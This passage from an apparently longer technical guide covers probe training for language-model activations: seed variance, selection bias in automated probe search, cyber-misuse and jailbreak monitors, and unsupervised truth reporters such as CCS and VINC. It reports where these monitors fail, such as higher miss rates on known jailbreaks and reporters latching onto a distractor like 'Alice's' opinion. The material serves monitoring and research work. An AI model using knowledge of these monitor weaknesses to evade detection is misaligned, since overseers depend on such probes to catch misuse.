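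AUROC and recall can also move in opposite directions. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested their spam probes on text messages, training with extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031 for one to ten positives. Both changes are small, and Tyagi and Heimersheim describe the results on this test as inconclusive.

A practical compromise is to shortlist the configurations whose AUROC is within noise of the best, then choose the one with the highest recall. Another is to select on recall at a 5% false positive rate, which allows ten false positives among the 200 validation negatives instead of the two allowed at 1%. A third is to select on AUROC restricted to low false positive rates, which the section on layers described.

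If different mistakes have different costs, a weighted error can take these into account:

weighted error = Σ (w_i × error_i) / Σ w_i.

Kramár and colleagues weight false alarms on ordinary prompts at 50, missed attacks at 5 and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions at 2. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. Weighting errors this way ties the choice of configuration to the intended use, but different weights can change which configuration wins. The weights should therefore be fixed before the sweep, and it helps to report results under alternative weights, as Kramár and colleagues do.

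A high score may not show what the model represents, because a powerful probe can learn the task by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in their 2019 paper *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict it. Since the labels have no meaning, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

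Suppose a linear probe scores 0.90 on the real task and 0.62 on the control, while an MLP scores 0.91 and 0.80. Their selectivities are 0.28 and 0.11. The MLP's extra 0.01 on the real task is poor evidence about the model, because the MLP can learn arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones.

When a control task uses whole texts, its random labels must be assigned to something that recurs, such as a topic or a template, and the same topics must appear in both the training and validation data. If every text gets its own random label, no probe can do better than chance on new texts, so the control is uninformative. The real task needs a grouped split, which keeps each topic out of one set or the other. The researcher should therefore run both tasks on the same ungrouped split to calculate selectivity, and use the grouped split to estimate performance. Someone who only wants a detector can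 skip the control task and test on new topics instead.

### An automated search that climbed noise

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to design probes. In this Google system, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on those that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it produced about 2,500 designs, each scored by a weighted validation error. The highest of 2,500 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, so luck could have made the best design look considerably better than it was.

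The validation error dropped sharply early in the search. Kramár and colleagues think much of this drop came from "climbing randomness", because some seeds happen to do better on the metric. The final designs improved on the original attention probe by less on the test data than the validation curve had suggested. Their remedy was to train each candidate with several seeds as part of its evaluation. Averaging over four seeds halves the noise from seeds but takes four times the compute. Picking the best seed for each design would have made the problem worse, since it gives every design more chances to be lucky.

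Averaging over seeds doesn't reduce the error from the validation texts. In an evolutionary search, this error can also persist across generations, because a new design shares much of its parent's code and is scored on the same validation texts. It may therefore inherit an advantage that exists only on those texts, though it doesn't inherit a lucky seed, since it gets new starting weights. Periodically scoring the leading designs on a second validation set would reveal such an advantage. Kramár and colleagues also recommend tracking metrics that the search doesn't optimise, and starting with small runs to find out why those metrics lag behind.

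The search still reduced weighted test error, from 3.53% for the attention probe to 2.53% for the final design, and the share of long attacks missed fell from 88% to 5%. But misses on a collection of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) rose from 2.4% to 11.3%, and false alarms on long harmless texts rose from zero to 1.7%. The search objective included neither of these error rates. On public datasets without a change in distribution, the searched designs and the plain attention probe had the same median AUROC, 0.975.

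## Measuring how much the seed matters

In the automated search described above, some designs scored well partly because of lucky seeds, so Kramár and colleagues trained each design several times. The number of runs needed depends on how much the score varies between seeds, which depends on what the seeds control.

### What a seed can change

A seed can control at least five things in a probing experiment:

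- the starting weights of the probe
- the batch order, if each training step uses only some of the texts
- the data split, meaning which texts go into the training, validation and test sets
- the training sample, such as which five positives the researcher draws from a pool of several hundred
- the training of the language model itself, including its own starting weights and data order.

When a paper reports a mean over ten seeds, the seeds may have controlled different things, such as the starting weights, the batch order or the data split. Kramár and colleagues used 100 seeds, which changed only the starting weights. The data stayed the same, and they computed every gradient on the whole training set, so there was no batch order to vary. Tyagi and Heimersheim used ten seeds for their main models and five for the Qwen models. Their seeds shuffled the data splits, so when a probe trained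 on a single spam email, the seed also determined which email it was. Cho and colleagues used three seeds, which controlled the train–test split, the assignment of questions to folds, and the random answers they generated for a rival method.

The spreads in these papers therefore measure different things. If the 100 starting points give similar results, the starting point hardly matters, but a different set of training texts might still produce a much better or worse probe.

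Researchers rarely retrain the language model with different seeds, because that takes far more compute than training a probe. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, with ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run had its own starting weights and its own order of training documents. The team trained probes on seven language tasks, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment. At each model size, the probe scores followed similar paths across the ten runs.

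The models' individual answers varied much more. On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, agreement between runs was about 0.5 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that a result about how well a probe can read a property would probably hold for a retrained model, but a result about one particular question might not. The models are tiny by current standards, so it's unclear how far this applies to larger ones. Someone with only one copy of a model can't measure this variation, so their results are about that model.

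### Why starting weights don't affect logistic regression

The section on ranges stated that a logistic regression with an L2 penalty has exactly one best set of weights. To see why, suppose two different weight vectors, u and v, both reached the lowest possible value, and consider the point halfway between them. The logistic loss is convex, which means that its value at the halfway point is at most the average of its values at u and v. The penalty at the halfway point is strictly below the average, because

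‖(u + v)/2‖² = ½‖u‖² + ½‖v‖² − ¼‖u − v‖².

For example, with a single weight, u = 1 and v = 3 have squares that average 5, while the halfway point, 2, has a square of 4. So the total at the halfway point would be lower than the supposed minimum, which is a contradiction. The offset usually has no penalty, but each set of weights has only one best offset, provided both classes are present.

A converged probe therefore changes only if the data changes. Scikit-learn's logistic regression accepts a seed, but the default solver ignores it. A loop over ten seeds then produces ten identical scores and a standard deviation of zero, which can be mistaken for stability. The seeds have to change the split or the training sample to be informative.

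The argument fails for an MLP probe. Swapping two hidden units in a trained probe, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change its output for any text, so the loss stays the same. Halfway between the original and swapped weights, the two units are identical, so the probe effectively has one fewer. Its loss there will usually be higher than at either end, which can't happen with a convex function. Different starting weights can also lead to solutions that differ by more than the order of their units, and these can have different scores.

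Attention probes have this problem even without an MLP, because their two sets of weights, q and w, depend on each other during training. The tokens that q scores highest at the start have the most influence on w, and w then affects which tokens q scores highest later. A run that starts with the highest scores at the end of each text may reach a different solution from one that starts with the highest scores in the middle. Kramár and colleagues also put a two-layer MLP before the attention step, which adds another source of variation.

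You can remove this randomness from a simple single-head attention probe by starting all its weights at zero and training on the full batch. Other solutions still exist, though, and a random start might have found a better one.

A linear probe's results should not depend on its starting weights, so any sensitivity to them is a sign of unfinished training. On the public datasets that Kramár and colleagues used, the best of 100 seeds beat the median seed by 0.014 AUROC for their linear probe, 0.012 for the designs from the automated search, and 0.007 for the attention probe. The simplest probe therefore gained the most, although they suggest, based on the 0.012 gain, that more complex architectures may benefit more from seed selection. The linear probe most likely gained so much because its training stopped too early, as its poor scores had already suggested, so each run's result still depended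 partly on its random starting weights.

### One hundred seeds for each architecture

For their main results on cyber-misuse, Kramár and colleagues trained each architecture with 100 seeds, chose the seed with the lowest validation loss (the weighted error from the previous section) and reported its test loss. The table below compares the chosen seed with the median seed and with the seed that had the lowest test loss, which can be identified only by looking at the test set.

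Some probes in the table share their training and differ only in how they combine token scores at test time. "Highest window" is the windowed rule from the previous section. "Highest token" adds up the highest single-token score from each attention head. "Running average" takes the peak of a moving average that gives recent tokens the most weight.

| Architecture | Median seed | Chosen on validation | Best on test |
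|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed attention, highest window | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Windowed attention, 20 heads, highest window | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Windowed attention, highest token | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| AlphaEvolve, early design | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Linear, mean | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
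| Windowed attention, 20 heads, highest token | 0.076 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| Highest token in training and testing | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| Linear, running average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |

Choosing the seed on validation data lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average across architectures, and by 0.003 at the median. The choice of architecture mattered more. According to the paper's text, the test loss at the median seed was 0.064 for the mean linear probe and 0.025 for the best architecture, a gap 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed. The 0.025 may come from the wrong column of the table, where it appears only among the chosen seeds and the lowest median is 0.027. With 0.027, the gap is still about 12 times the median gain.

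The comparison still exaggerates the importance of architecture. The gap is less than five times the average gain from choosing a seed, which is 0.008. The linear probe is also a weak baseline if it wasn't fully trained. Moving from the ordinary attention probe to the best windowed one lowers the median loss by 0.011, which is not much more than the average gain from choosing a seed.

The same applies to the public datasets. Kramár and colleagues report that the best architecture beat the linear probe by 0.109 in AUROC, ten times the average advantage of the best seed over the median one. The AlphaEvolve designs beat a stronger baseline, the properly solved logistic regression from Kantamneni and colleagues, by an average of 0.031, about three times the seed effect. The paper's advice to search over architectures before seeds is still sound, but architecture matters less relative to the seed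 than the tenfold ratio suggests.

#### Why validation found only a third of the gain

Choosing the seed using the test results would have lowered the loss by 0.021 on average. Choosing it using validation results lowered the loss by 0.008, or roughly a third as much. Most of that 0.008 came from the two architectures with a median of 0.076, and without them the share falls to about a fifth. For the linear probe with a running average, the seed chosen on validation was slightly worse than the median seed.

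A simple model explains the share. Suppose that validation and test losses across seeds are roughly normal, with a correlation of ρ, and that the test losses have a standard deviation of σ. The best of 100 seeds on the test set is then about 2.51σ better than average, while the best on validation is better by only

ρ × 2.51σ.

Choosing the seed on validation data therefore captures a share ρ of the gain, so a share of a third implies a correlation of only about 0.35. This is plausible, given how much the validation and test prompts differed. Kramár and colleagues think a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen seed closer to the best one.

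Under this model, one row of the table is weak evidence. With ρ = 0.35, the chosen seed's test loss has a standard deviation of about 0.94σ around its expected value, which is 37% of the gain available, so a single architecture could easily capture anywhere from about zero to 70% of that gain. The one negative result is only just outside that range, so it isn't good evidence that validation is misleading for that probe. The lowest test loss is the best of 100 noisy results, so the gain available was probably somewhat smaller than it looks.

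#### Why some probes vary more than others

The two linear probes in the table show that the effect of the seed can depend on how token scores are combined. The running-average version is a trained mean probe that combines token scores differently at test time. The best seed on the test set beat the median by 0.003 for the mean and by 0.037 for the running average. For the windowed attention probes, switching from the highest window to the highest token also increased this gap, from 0.005 to 0.013 for the standard version and from 0.005 to 0.054 for the one with 20 heads.

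The large variance across seeds is probably due to the length of some test prompts. The long harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens, and a maximum over that many tokens depends on a few extreme scores, which small differences in the weights can change. The three architectures with the largest gaps also had the highest false alarm rates on these prompts at their chosen seeds, between 6.5% and 13.6%, while none of the other seven exceeded 2%. When seed variance is this large, it is worth trying a different aggregation before training another hundred seeds.

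### How many seeds are enough

A standard deviation calculated from a few seeds is itself very uncertain. If k seeds have an observed standard deviation of s, and the scores are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from

s × √((k − 1)/χ²_high) to s × √((k − 1)/χ²_low).

Here χ²_low and χ²_high are the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The last column of the table gives the 95% margin of error for the mean score, also as a multiple of s.

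| Seeds | True standard deviation, as a multiple of s | Margin for the mean, as a multiple of s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | ±2.5 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | ±1.2 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | ±0.72 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | ±0.47 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.2 | ±0.20 |

If the results from three seeds have a standard deviation of 0.01, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.063. Ten seeds narrow this range to between 0.007 and 0.018, which is good enough for most purposes. Going from ten seeds to 100 takes ten times the compute and usually doesn't change any decisions.

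Cho and colleagues report that, over three seeds, the standard deviation of the probe's AUROC was below 0.02 for ten of their 11 models. This is weak evidence of stability for any one model, because a model with a true standard deviation of 0.05 would still produce a value below 0.02 about 15% of the time. But this is very unlikely to happen in ten of 11 models, so the overall conclusion that these probes are stable seems right.

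Cho and colleagues found a worrying exception when they trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. The standard deviation across seeds was about 0.20 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. Scores of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 have this standard deviation, so a probe could appear to transfer well with one seed and do worse than guessing with another. The margin for a mean over three such seeds is ±0.50, which covers every plausible AUROC. Cho and colleagues suggest that the dataset and the model may be mismatched. Running another 20 seeds would show whether the scores vary smoothly or fall into two groups, with some probes ranking the classes correctly on the new dataset and others reversing them.

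The intervals in the table also assume no rare failures. If one seed in ten produces a useless probe, the chance of seeing no failures is 73% with three seeds and 35% with ten. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 29 seeds. Language model training can fail in a similar way. Among the ten largest models that van der Wal and colleagues studied, two had sudden spikes in their training loss and unusual accuracy at the end. A random sample of three of those ten runs would miss both outliers almost half the time.

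A plot of every seed's score is more useful than a mean and standard deviation, especially for attention and MLP probes. Two bad seeds among 20 can produce the same standard deviation as moderate variation across all 20, but the two cases call for different responses.

### Seed spread and test-sampling error

Even 100 seeds can't show how much the score would change with a different set of test texts. If every run uses the same 400 texts, and those texts happen to be easy, all the scores will be too high.

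In the running example, the test-sampling error at an AUROC of 0.90 is 0.016. Suppose an attention probe's scores have a standard deviation of 0.005 between seeds. The standard error of the average over k seeds is then roughly

√(0.016² + 0.005²/k).

This gives 0.0168 for one seed and 0.0161 for ten. The nine extra seeds barely reduce the uncertainty, but four times as many test texts would roughly halve it. Reporting the result as 0.900 ± 0.0016, using only the spread over ten seeds, would understate the uncertainty by a factor of ten.

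The larger the test set, the more the seed matters relative to sampling error, and this can vary within one study. Kramár and colleagues list 33,132 short harmless prompts in their test data, enough to measure a false alarm rate of 0.3% with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. They list only 320 multi-turn attacks, so a miss rate of 26% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which running more seeds will not reduce.

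A large test set doesn't replace running multiple seeds. Cho and colleagues added their probe's direction to a model's activations to test whether this changed how often the model answered incorrectly. They used a single seed and relied on 617 held-out questions for statistical power. With that many questions, they could detect an effect of this particular direction, but they couldn't measure how much the effect would vary if they trained the probe on a different split.

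If the seed changes the test set, the spread across seeds mixes the two kinds of error. In the running example, choosing a new set of 400 test texts for each seed would produce a spread of about 0.015 (slightly below 0.016 because the test sets overlap) even if the probe never changed. If Cho and colleagues held out a fifth of the 817 questions for each seed, with one correct and one incorrect answer per question, test sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.015. Their values below 0.02 may therefore reflect very little variation in the probes.

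A hundred random splits of the same 2,000 texts share data, so their results aren't independent. Dividing the standard deviation of those results by √100 gives a margin of error that is much too small.

To measure the sources separately, a researcher can change one at a time:

1. Keep the data fixed and train with ten or more sets of starting weights. The standard deviation of the test scores is the variation due to starting weights. For a converged logistic regression this step is unnecessary.
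2. Keep the starting weights and the test set fixed, and train on different random subsets of the training texts, such as 80% of them each time. This shows how much the training sample matters, though the overlap between subsets makes the variation look smaller than it would be with entirely new texts.
3. Keep the trained probes fixed and resample the test texts with replacement 1,000 times or more. Each resample should be the same for every seed. The standard deviation of the average AUROC across resamples is the test-sampling error.

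Training the logistic regression in the running example on 100 subsets of the training data takes a little over three minutes. Resampling the test texts requires no training if the researcher has saved every probe's score for every text.

Xavier Bouthillier and colleagues measured several of these sources in their 2021 paper *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Across several deep-learning tasks, they found that the choice of data usually contributed more variation than the starting weights. They recommend varying as many sources as possible between runs when estimating how well a method performs. Holding a source fixed gives every run the same unknown error, which averaging can't reduce.

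Changing one source of randomness at a time shows where the variation comes from, while changing them all together gives a better estimate of a method's overall performance. Separate seeds for the starting weights, batch order and split allow both, but a single global seed only allows changing them all together.

### Where to spend the seeds

During a sweep, the aim is to rank configurations, and extra seeds help only until the noise from the validation texts dominates. In the running example, the part of that noise that differs between configurations has a standard deviation of about 0.005. Suppose the seed standard deviation for an attention probe is 0.010. The noise in a configuration's average score over k seeds is then

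√(0.010²/k + 0.005²).

| Seeds per configuration | Noise in the validation score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.005 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few seeds. Seed noise and validation-sampling noise are equal when k = (0.010/0.005)² = 4, and beyond that, adding validation texts helps more than adding seeds. If the two standard deviations were equal, even one seed per configuration would be defensible for a first pass.

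This is a reason to add seeds in stages. Suppose the sweep has 120 attention-probe configurations, 60 at each of two layers, and each fit takes 20 seconds.

| Stage | Fits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Three seeds for all 120 configurations | 360 | 2 hours |
| Twenty new seeds for the best five | 100 | 33 minutes |
| Twenty more new seeds for the winner | 20 | 7 minutes |

Using 20 seeds for every configuration would take more than 13 hours, most of it spent on probes that were never going to win.

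Each stage needs new seeds because the configurations that survive have probably had lucky seeds. If all 120 configurations were equally good, seed noise alone would make the highest average over three seeds too high by about 0.015. Including those three seeds in the later averages would keep some of that error. The researcher should then score the final 20 probes on the test set.

For logistic regression, the time is better spent repeating cross-validation with different folds for the few best configurations. Ten repeats of five-fold cross-validation for five configurations take 250 fits, or about eight minutes. The repeats show whether the winner depends on how the texts were assigned to folds.

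### Deploying the best seed and reporting a typical one

A team building a monitor needs only one good probe, so it can train 100 and deploy the one with the best validation score, as long as it measures that probe's performance on test data. But someone deciding whether to adopt a method needs to know what a typical run achieves. For the windowed attention probe with 20 heads that uses the highest token, the chosen seed's test loss was 0.045, while someone who trains the probe once should expect a loss closer to 0.076.

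Both figures are legitimate, but the first comes from training 100 probes and selecting one, so readers need the number of seeds and the selection rule to interpret it. Kramár and colleagues put the chosen seeds in their main results and list the medians in an appendix. When they compare architectures statistically, they also simulate choosing the best of 100 seeds for each one. For further experiments, they chose the windowed attention probe with the highest window over the version with the highest token because its error bars were much smaller, although its test error was slightly higher (2.64% against 2.50%). The medians in the earlier table also favour the highest window version.

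How many seeds are worth training for deployment? Return to the attention probe with a seed standard deviation of 0.005, and suppose the validation noise that differs between seeds is also 0.005. If the validation texts resemble those in deployment, picking the best of k seeds improves the true AUROC by about

(average maximum of k normal draws) × 0.005² / √(0.005² + 0.005²).

This gain is 0.005 for ten seeds and 0.009 for 100, so ten seeds give more than half the gain with a tenth of the training runs. If deployment data differ from the validation texts, the gain may be much smaller, as it was for most of the architectures in the 100-seed study.

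Another option is to keep all ten probes and average their scores before the sigmoid. Because the logistic loss is convex in the score, the averaged score has a loss no higher than the mean loss of the ten probes on any set of texts. AUROC has no such guarantee, but it usually improves too. Running ten probes instead of one still takes little compute compared with running the language model. If the probes are linear and all aggregate by mean, or all by last token, averaging their weights produces a single probe that gives the same scores as averaging the ten probes' scores. This doesn't work for MLP probes, because two good ones may have their hidden units in a different order, and averaging their weights could produce a much worse probe than either.

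## Sweeping reporters that are trained without labels

In all the sweeps so far, researchers used labelled validation data to choose the best probe. Reporters are meant for questions that people can't label reliably, so a researcher who sweeps them may have only an unsupervised loss to choose by. Different starting weights can also produce very different reporters, which can't happen with a converged logistic regression.

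### How contrast-consistent search works

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), the best-known reporter trained without labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

1. Turn each yes-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, and the researcher doesn't need to know which.
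2. Run both texts through the language model and save the last token's activation for each.
3. Normalise the two groups separately, by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
4. Train a linear probe with a sigmoid, which gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

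(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

5. Answer a new question by checking whether ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻) is above 0.5.

The first term in the loss penalizes inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence, since one of the probabilities should be close to 0. Here is the loss for three invented pairs.

| Pair | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
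|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Inconsistent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

Without the confidence term, the undecided pair would have a loss of zero. With the term, swapping the good pair's probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9 still leaves its loss at 0.01. A probe that is right about everything can therefore have the same loss as one that is wrong about everything, so the researcher has to determine the probe's sign, meaning whether its answers are right or reversed, separately.

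Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on most of the same datasets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained on labels.

### What ten restarts can fix

The CCS loss isn't convex, so training can stop in different places depending on where it starts. For example, a probe without an offset might assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to a pair, which gives a loss of 0.01. Reversing the sign of every weight swaps the probabilities but doesn't change the loss. Halfway between these two probes, every weight is zero, so both probabilities are 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. A convex loss could be no higher than 0.01 there.

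Burns and colleagues dealt with this by training ten times from random starting weights and keeping the run with the lowest unsupervised loss. Each run used AdamW for 1,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.01, which they chose because it consistently reached a low unsupervised loss. If one run in five finds the best minimum, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one of ten runs will find it.

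The starting weights matter more on some datasets than on others. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS from 30 seeds on each of nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation for six of these datasets, with probes that read either the answer token or the full stop after it.

| Dataset | Answer token | Full stop |
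|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 99% ± 0 | 99% ± 0 |
| Amazon reviews | 93% ± 0 | 93% ± 0 |
| IMDB reviews | 87% ± 0 | 87% ± 7 |
| EntailmentBank (ent_bank) | 79% ± 10 | 82% ± 16 |
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 71% ± 14 | 85% ± 6 |
| RTE (a similar task) | 54% ± 6 | 54% ± 7 |

One run would have been enough on the first two datasets, but a single run on EntailmentBank is weak evidence about the method, and someone could easily publish a lucky result.

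Restarts help when training gets stuck, but not when the loss has several good solutions and only one of them is truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy the loss. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a company, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for the rest. Every pair would then be perfectly consistent and confident, so the loss would be zero, although the outputs would have nothing to do with truth. A linear probe can do this if the activations encode whether the answer matches the property.

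*Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* also tested this experimentally. One experiment added "Alice thinks it's positive" or "Alice thinks it's negative" to movie reviews at random, and the unsupervised probes were prone to pick up Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another, Alice was an anti-capitalist who always answered wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. About half of the probes learned the feature tied to Alice, according to a talk of the same name. If each run has an even chance of finding either feature, ten restarts will include both kinds of probe 99.8% of the time. The sweep then keeps the probe with the lowest loss, and nothing in the loss ensures that this is the truthful one.

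Agreement between restarts does not show that a reporter is truthful either. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) measured the cosine similarity between CCS directions from different seeds in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. This similarity is 1 when two directions are identical. On RTE, with UnifiedQA's encoder, it averaged 0.97 but accuracy was only 52%, so the restarts had reliably found something other than the answer.

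### Low loss on the training pairs

Suppose the 2,000 texts in the running example are yes-no questions, each turned into a pair. The 1,200 training pairs give 2,400 vectors of width 4,096. Because there are still fewer vectors than dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit a random shuffle of 600 yeses and 600 noes with a training loss close to zero, as with the random labels in the first section.

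The loss therefore has to be checked on pairs the probe hasn't seen. A useful baseline is a probe that outputs the same probability p for every input. Its loss is (2p − 1)² + p², which is lowest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.2. Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, replicated CCS and found that its loss on test pairs was sometimes above 0.2. The probe often called both halves of a pair true or both false, but its accuracy was still high because it tended to be more confident when it was right.

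Removing weight decay made the test loss much worse and lowered accuracy somewhat. Roger used AdamW's default decay of 0.01. With Burns and colleagues' learning rate and one step per epoch, the formula from the section on ranges gives a total shrinkage of about 10%, far more than in most of the published settings examined there. Decay is therefore worth sweeping for CCS, and one can choose it without labels by comparing the loss on held-out pairs.

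Burns replied that the distinction between training and test data matters less for an unsupervised method, because researchers can always add the questions they want answered to the training set. This holds for accuracy on those questions, but choosing between reporters by their loss still requires held-out pairs, because a reporter that gives arbitrary answers can have a very low training loss.

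Roger also tested the last layer of GPT-J, an older language model, when a distracting phrase such as "That's right!" followed the answer. Accuracy sometimes fell sharply, but it fell less eight layers earlier. Burns and colleagues had mostly used the last layer for simplicity, so a new sweep should include middle layers. Roger warns that the original code has major bugs and recommends his own version or EleutherAI's.

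### Replacing restarts with an eigenvector

EleutherAI and collaborators started a follow-up project in 2023 to make reporters more robust. Their method, VINC, is named after variance, invariance and negative covariance, and it needs several paraphrases of every statement and of its negation. VINC-S is a version that adds supervision.

Let w be a direction of length 1, let s⁺ be a statement's score along w, averaged over its paraphrases, and let s⁻ be the same for its negation. VINC-S looks for the w that maximises

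α[Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻)] − βV − 2γ Cov(s⁺, s⁻) + κG.

| Term | Weight | What makes it higher | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | α | Scores that differ widely between statements | Statements and negations |
| Paraphrase invariance | β | A low V, the average variance among paraphrases of one statement | Paraphrases |
| Negation consistency | γ | Scores for a statement and its negation that move in opposite directions | Matched pairs |
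| Supervision | κ | A large G, which grows with the squared gap between the average scores of true and false statements | Labels |

(EleutherAI writes the last weight as σ, which would be easy to confuse with the sigmoid.)

Every term is quadratic in w, so the objective equals wᵀAw, where A is a symmetric 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Among vectors of length 1, the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue maximizes the objective. Standard software finds this eigenvector from almost any starting point, so the probe needs no restarts and the result doesn't vary with the starting weights.

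The sign is still unknown, because w and −w give the same value. If the two largest eigenvalues are nearly equal, a slightly different sample of pairs may also swap the order of their eigenvectors. It is worth saving the gap between the eigenvalues and refitting on random subsets of the pairs.

The four weights α, β, γ and κ are the new hyperparameters. Only their three ratios matter, because multiplying all four by the same number changes nothing. These ratios can change which direction the method picks. Suppose there are two candidate directions. Along the first, s⁺ and s⁻ each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.8. Along the second, they each have a variance of 3 and a covariance of 1.5. With β = κ = 0 and α = 1, the objective is 2 + 1.6γ for the first direction and 6 − 3γ for the second. The method picks the first direction only if γ is above about 0.87. Below that, it picks the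 second, which has a large variance but tends to give a statement and its negation similar scores.

Two older methods are special cases. Using only the supervision term gives a difference-of-means probe. Setting α = γ, with the other weights at zero, gives the top principal component of the differences x⁺ − x⁻, the direction along which they vary most. This follows from Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻) − 2 Cov(s⁺, s⁻). Burns and colleagues had already tried this principal component, and it scored only 1.1 points below CCS.

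#### How VINC-S performed

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on Quirky Models, a benchmark with 12 tasks. The benchmark's models make systematic errors when the prompt mentions Bob and answer truthfully when it mentions Alice. EleutherAI trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's harder ones. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over all layers, using paraphrases in a standard template.

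| Reporter | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Difference of means | 0.63 |
| Top principal component of the differences | 0.611 |

The best settings all included the confidence term and left out negation consistency. Including negation consistency lowered performance when averaged over all layers, which is a problem for the whole approach because negation consistency was the original reason to expect these methods to find truth. Paraphrase invariance helped slightly at most. Some of the 0.018 lead over the difference of means is probably selection bias, because it compares the best result of a sweep with a single fixed setting. EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

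VINC is nevertheless the default in *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a Python library for training reporters. With its default settings, the library trains VINC at each layer, along with a logistic regression for comparison. It also offers the original CCS and a version that uses LBFGS instead of Adam. Laurito and colleagues give shorter training time as VINC's main advantage over CCS, so the default shouldn't be taken as evidence that VINC is more accurate.

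Schouten and Bloem reached a similar solution by examining what the CCS loss does. On the five datasets where CCS worked well, probes that read the answer token scored between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term, but between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term. They conclude that the confidence term not only rules out undecided answers but also steers the probe towards directions with high variance. In a direction where activations barely vary, every probability is near 0.5, so every pair trivially looks consistent.

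They argue that a direction should be judged by how little x⁺ + x⁻ varies along it relative to the activations themselves. This problem can also be solved with eigenvectors. On those five datasets, their two versions matched the median CCS run to within about two points, without restarts. They also found that CCS was unreliable on datasets whose pairs didn't isolate a single feature. For such datasets, improving the pairs makes more sense than running more restarts.

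### Where labels come back in

An unsupervised method can use labels in several places without anyone training on them. The table shows how four studies made their choices.

| Source | Sign | Layer | Loss weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Test labels | Usually the last; encoder or decoder by unsupervised loss | None |
| Fry and colleagues, tuned for accuracy | Test labels | The last | Training labels |
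| EleutherAI | Labelled examples | Labelled validation AUROC, or an average over all layers | Compared by labelled test AUROC |
| *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) | Benchmark labels | Benchmark labels | None |

Burns and colleagues also balanced the true and false answers in their datasets, which takes labels too.

Choosing the sign needs very little information. If a reporter separates true from false with 80% accuracy, 15 random labels give the correct sign 99.6% of the time. At 60% accuracy, they do so only 79% of the time. Burns and colleagues describe a way to choose the sign without labels. If the reporter puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group that the joined statement falls into should be the false one. This works only if the language model can judge combined statements, and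 Burns and colleagues present it as possible in principle.

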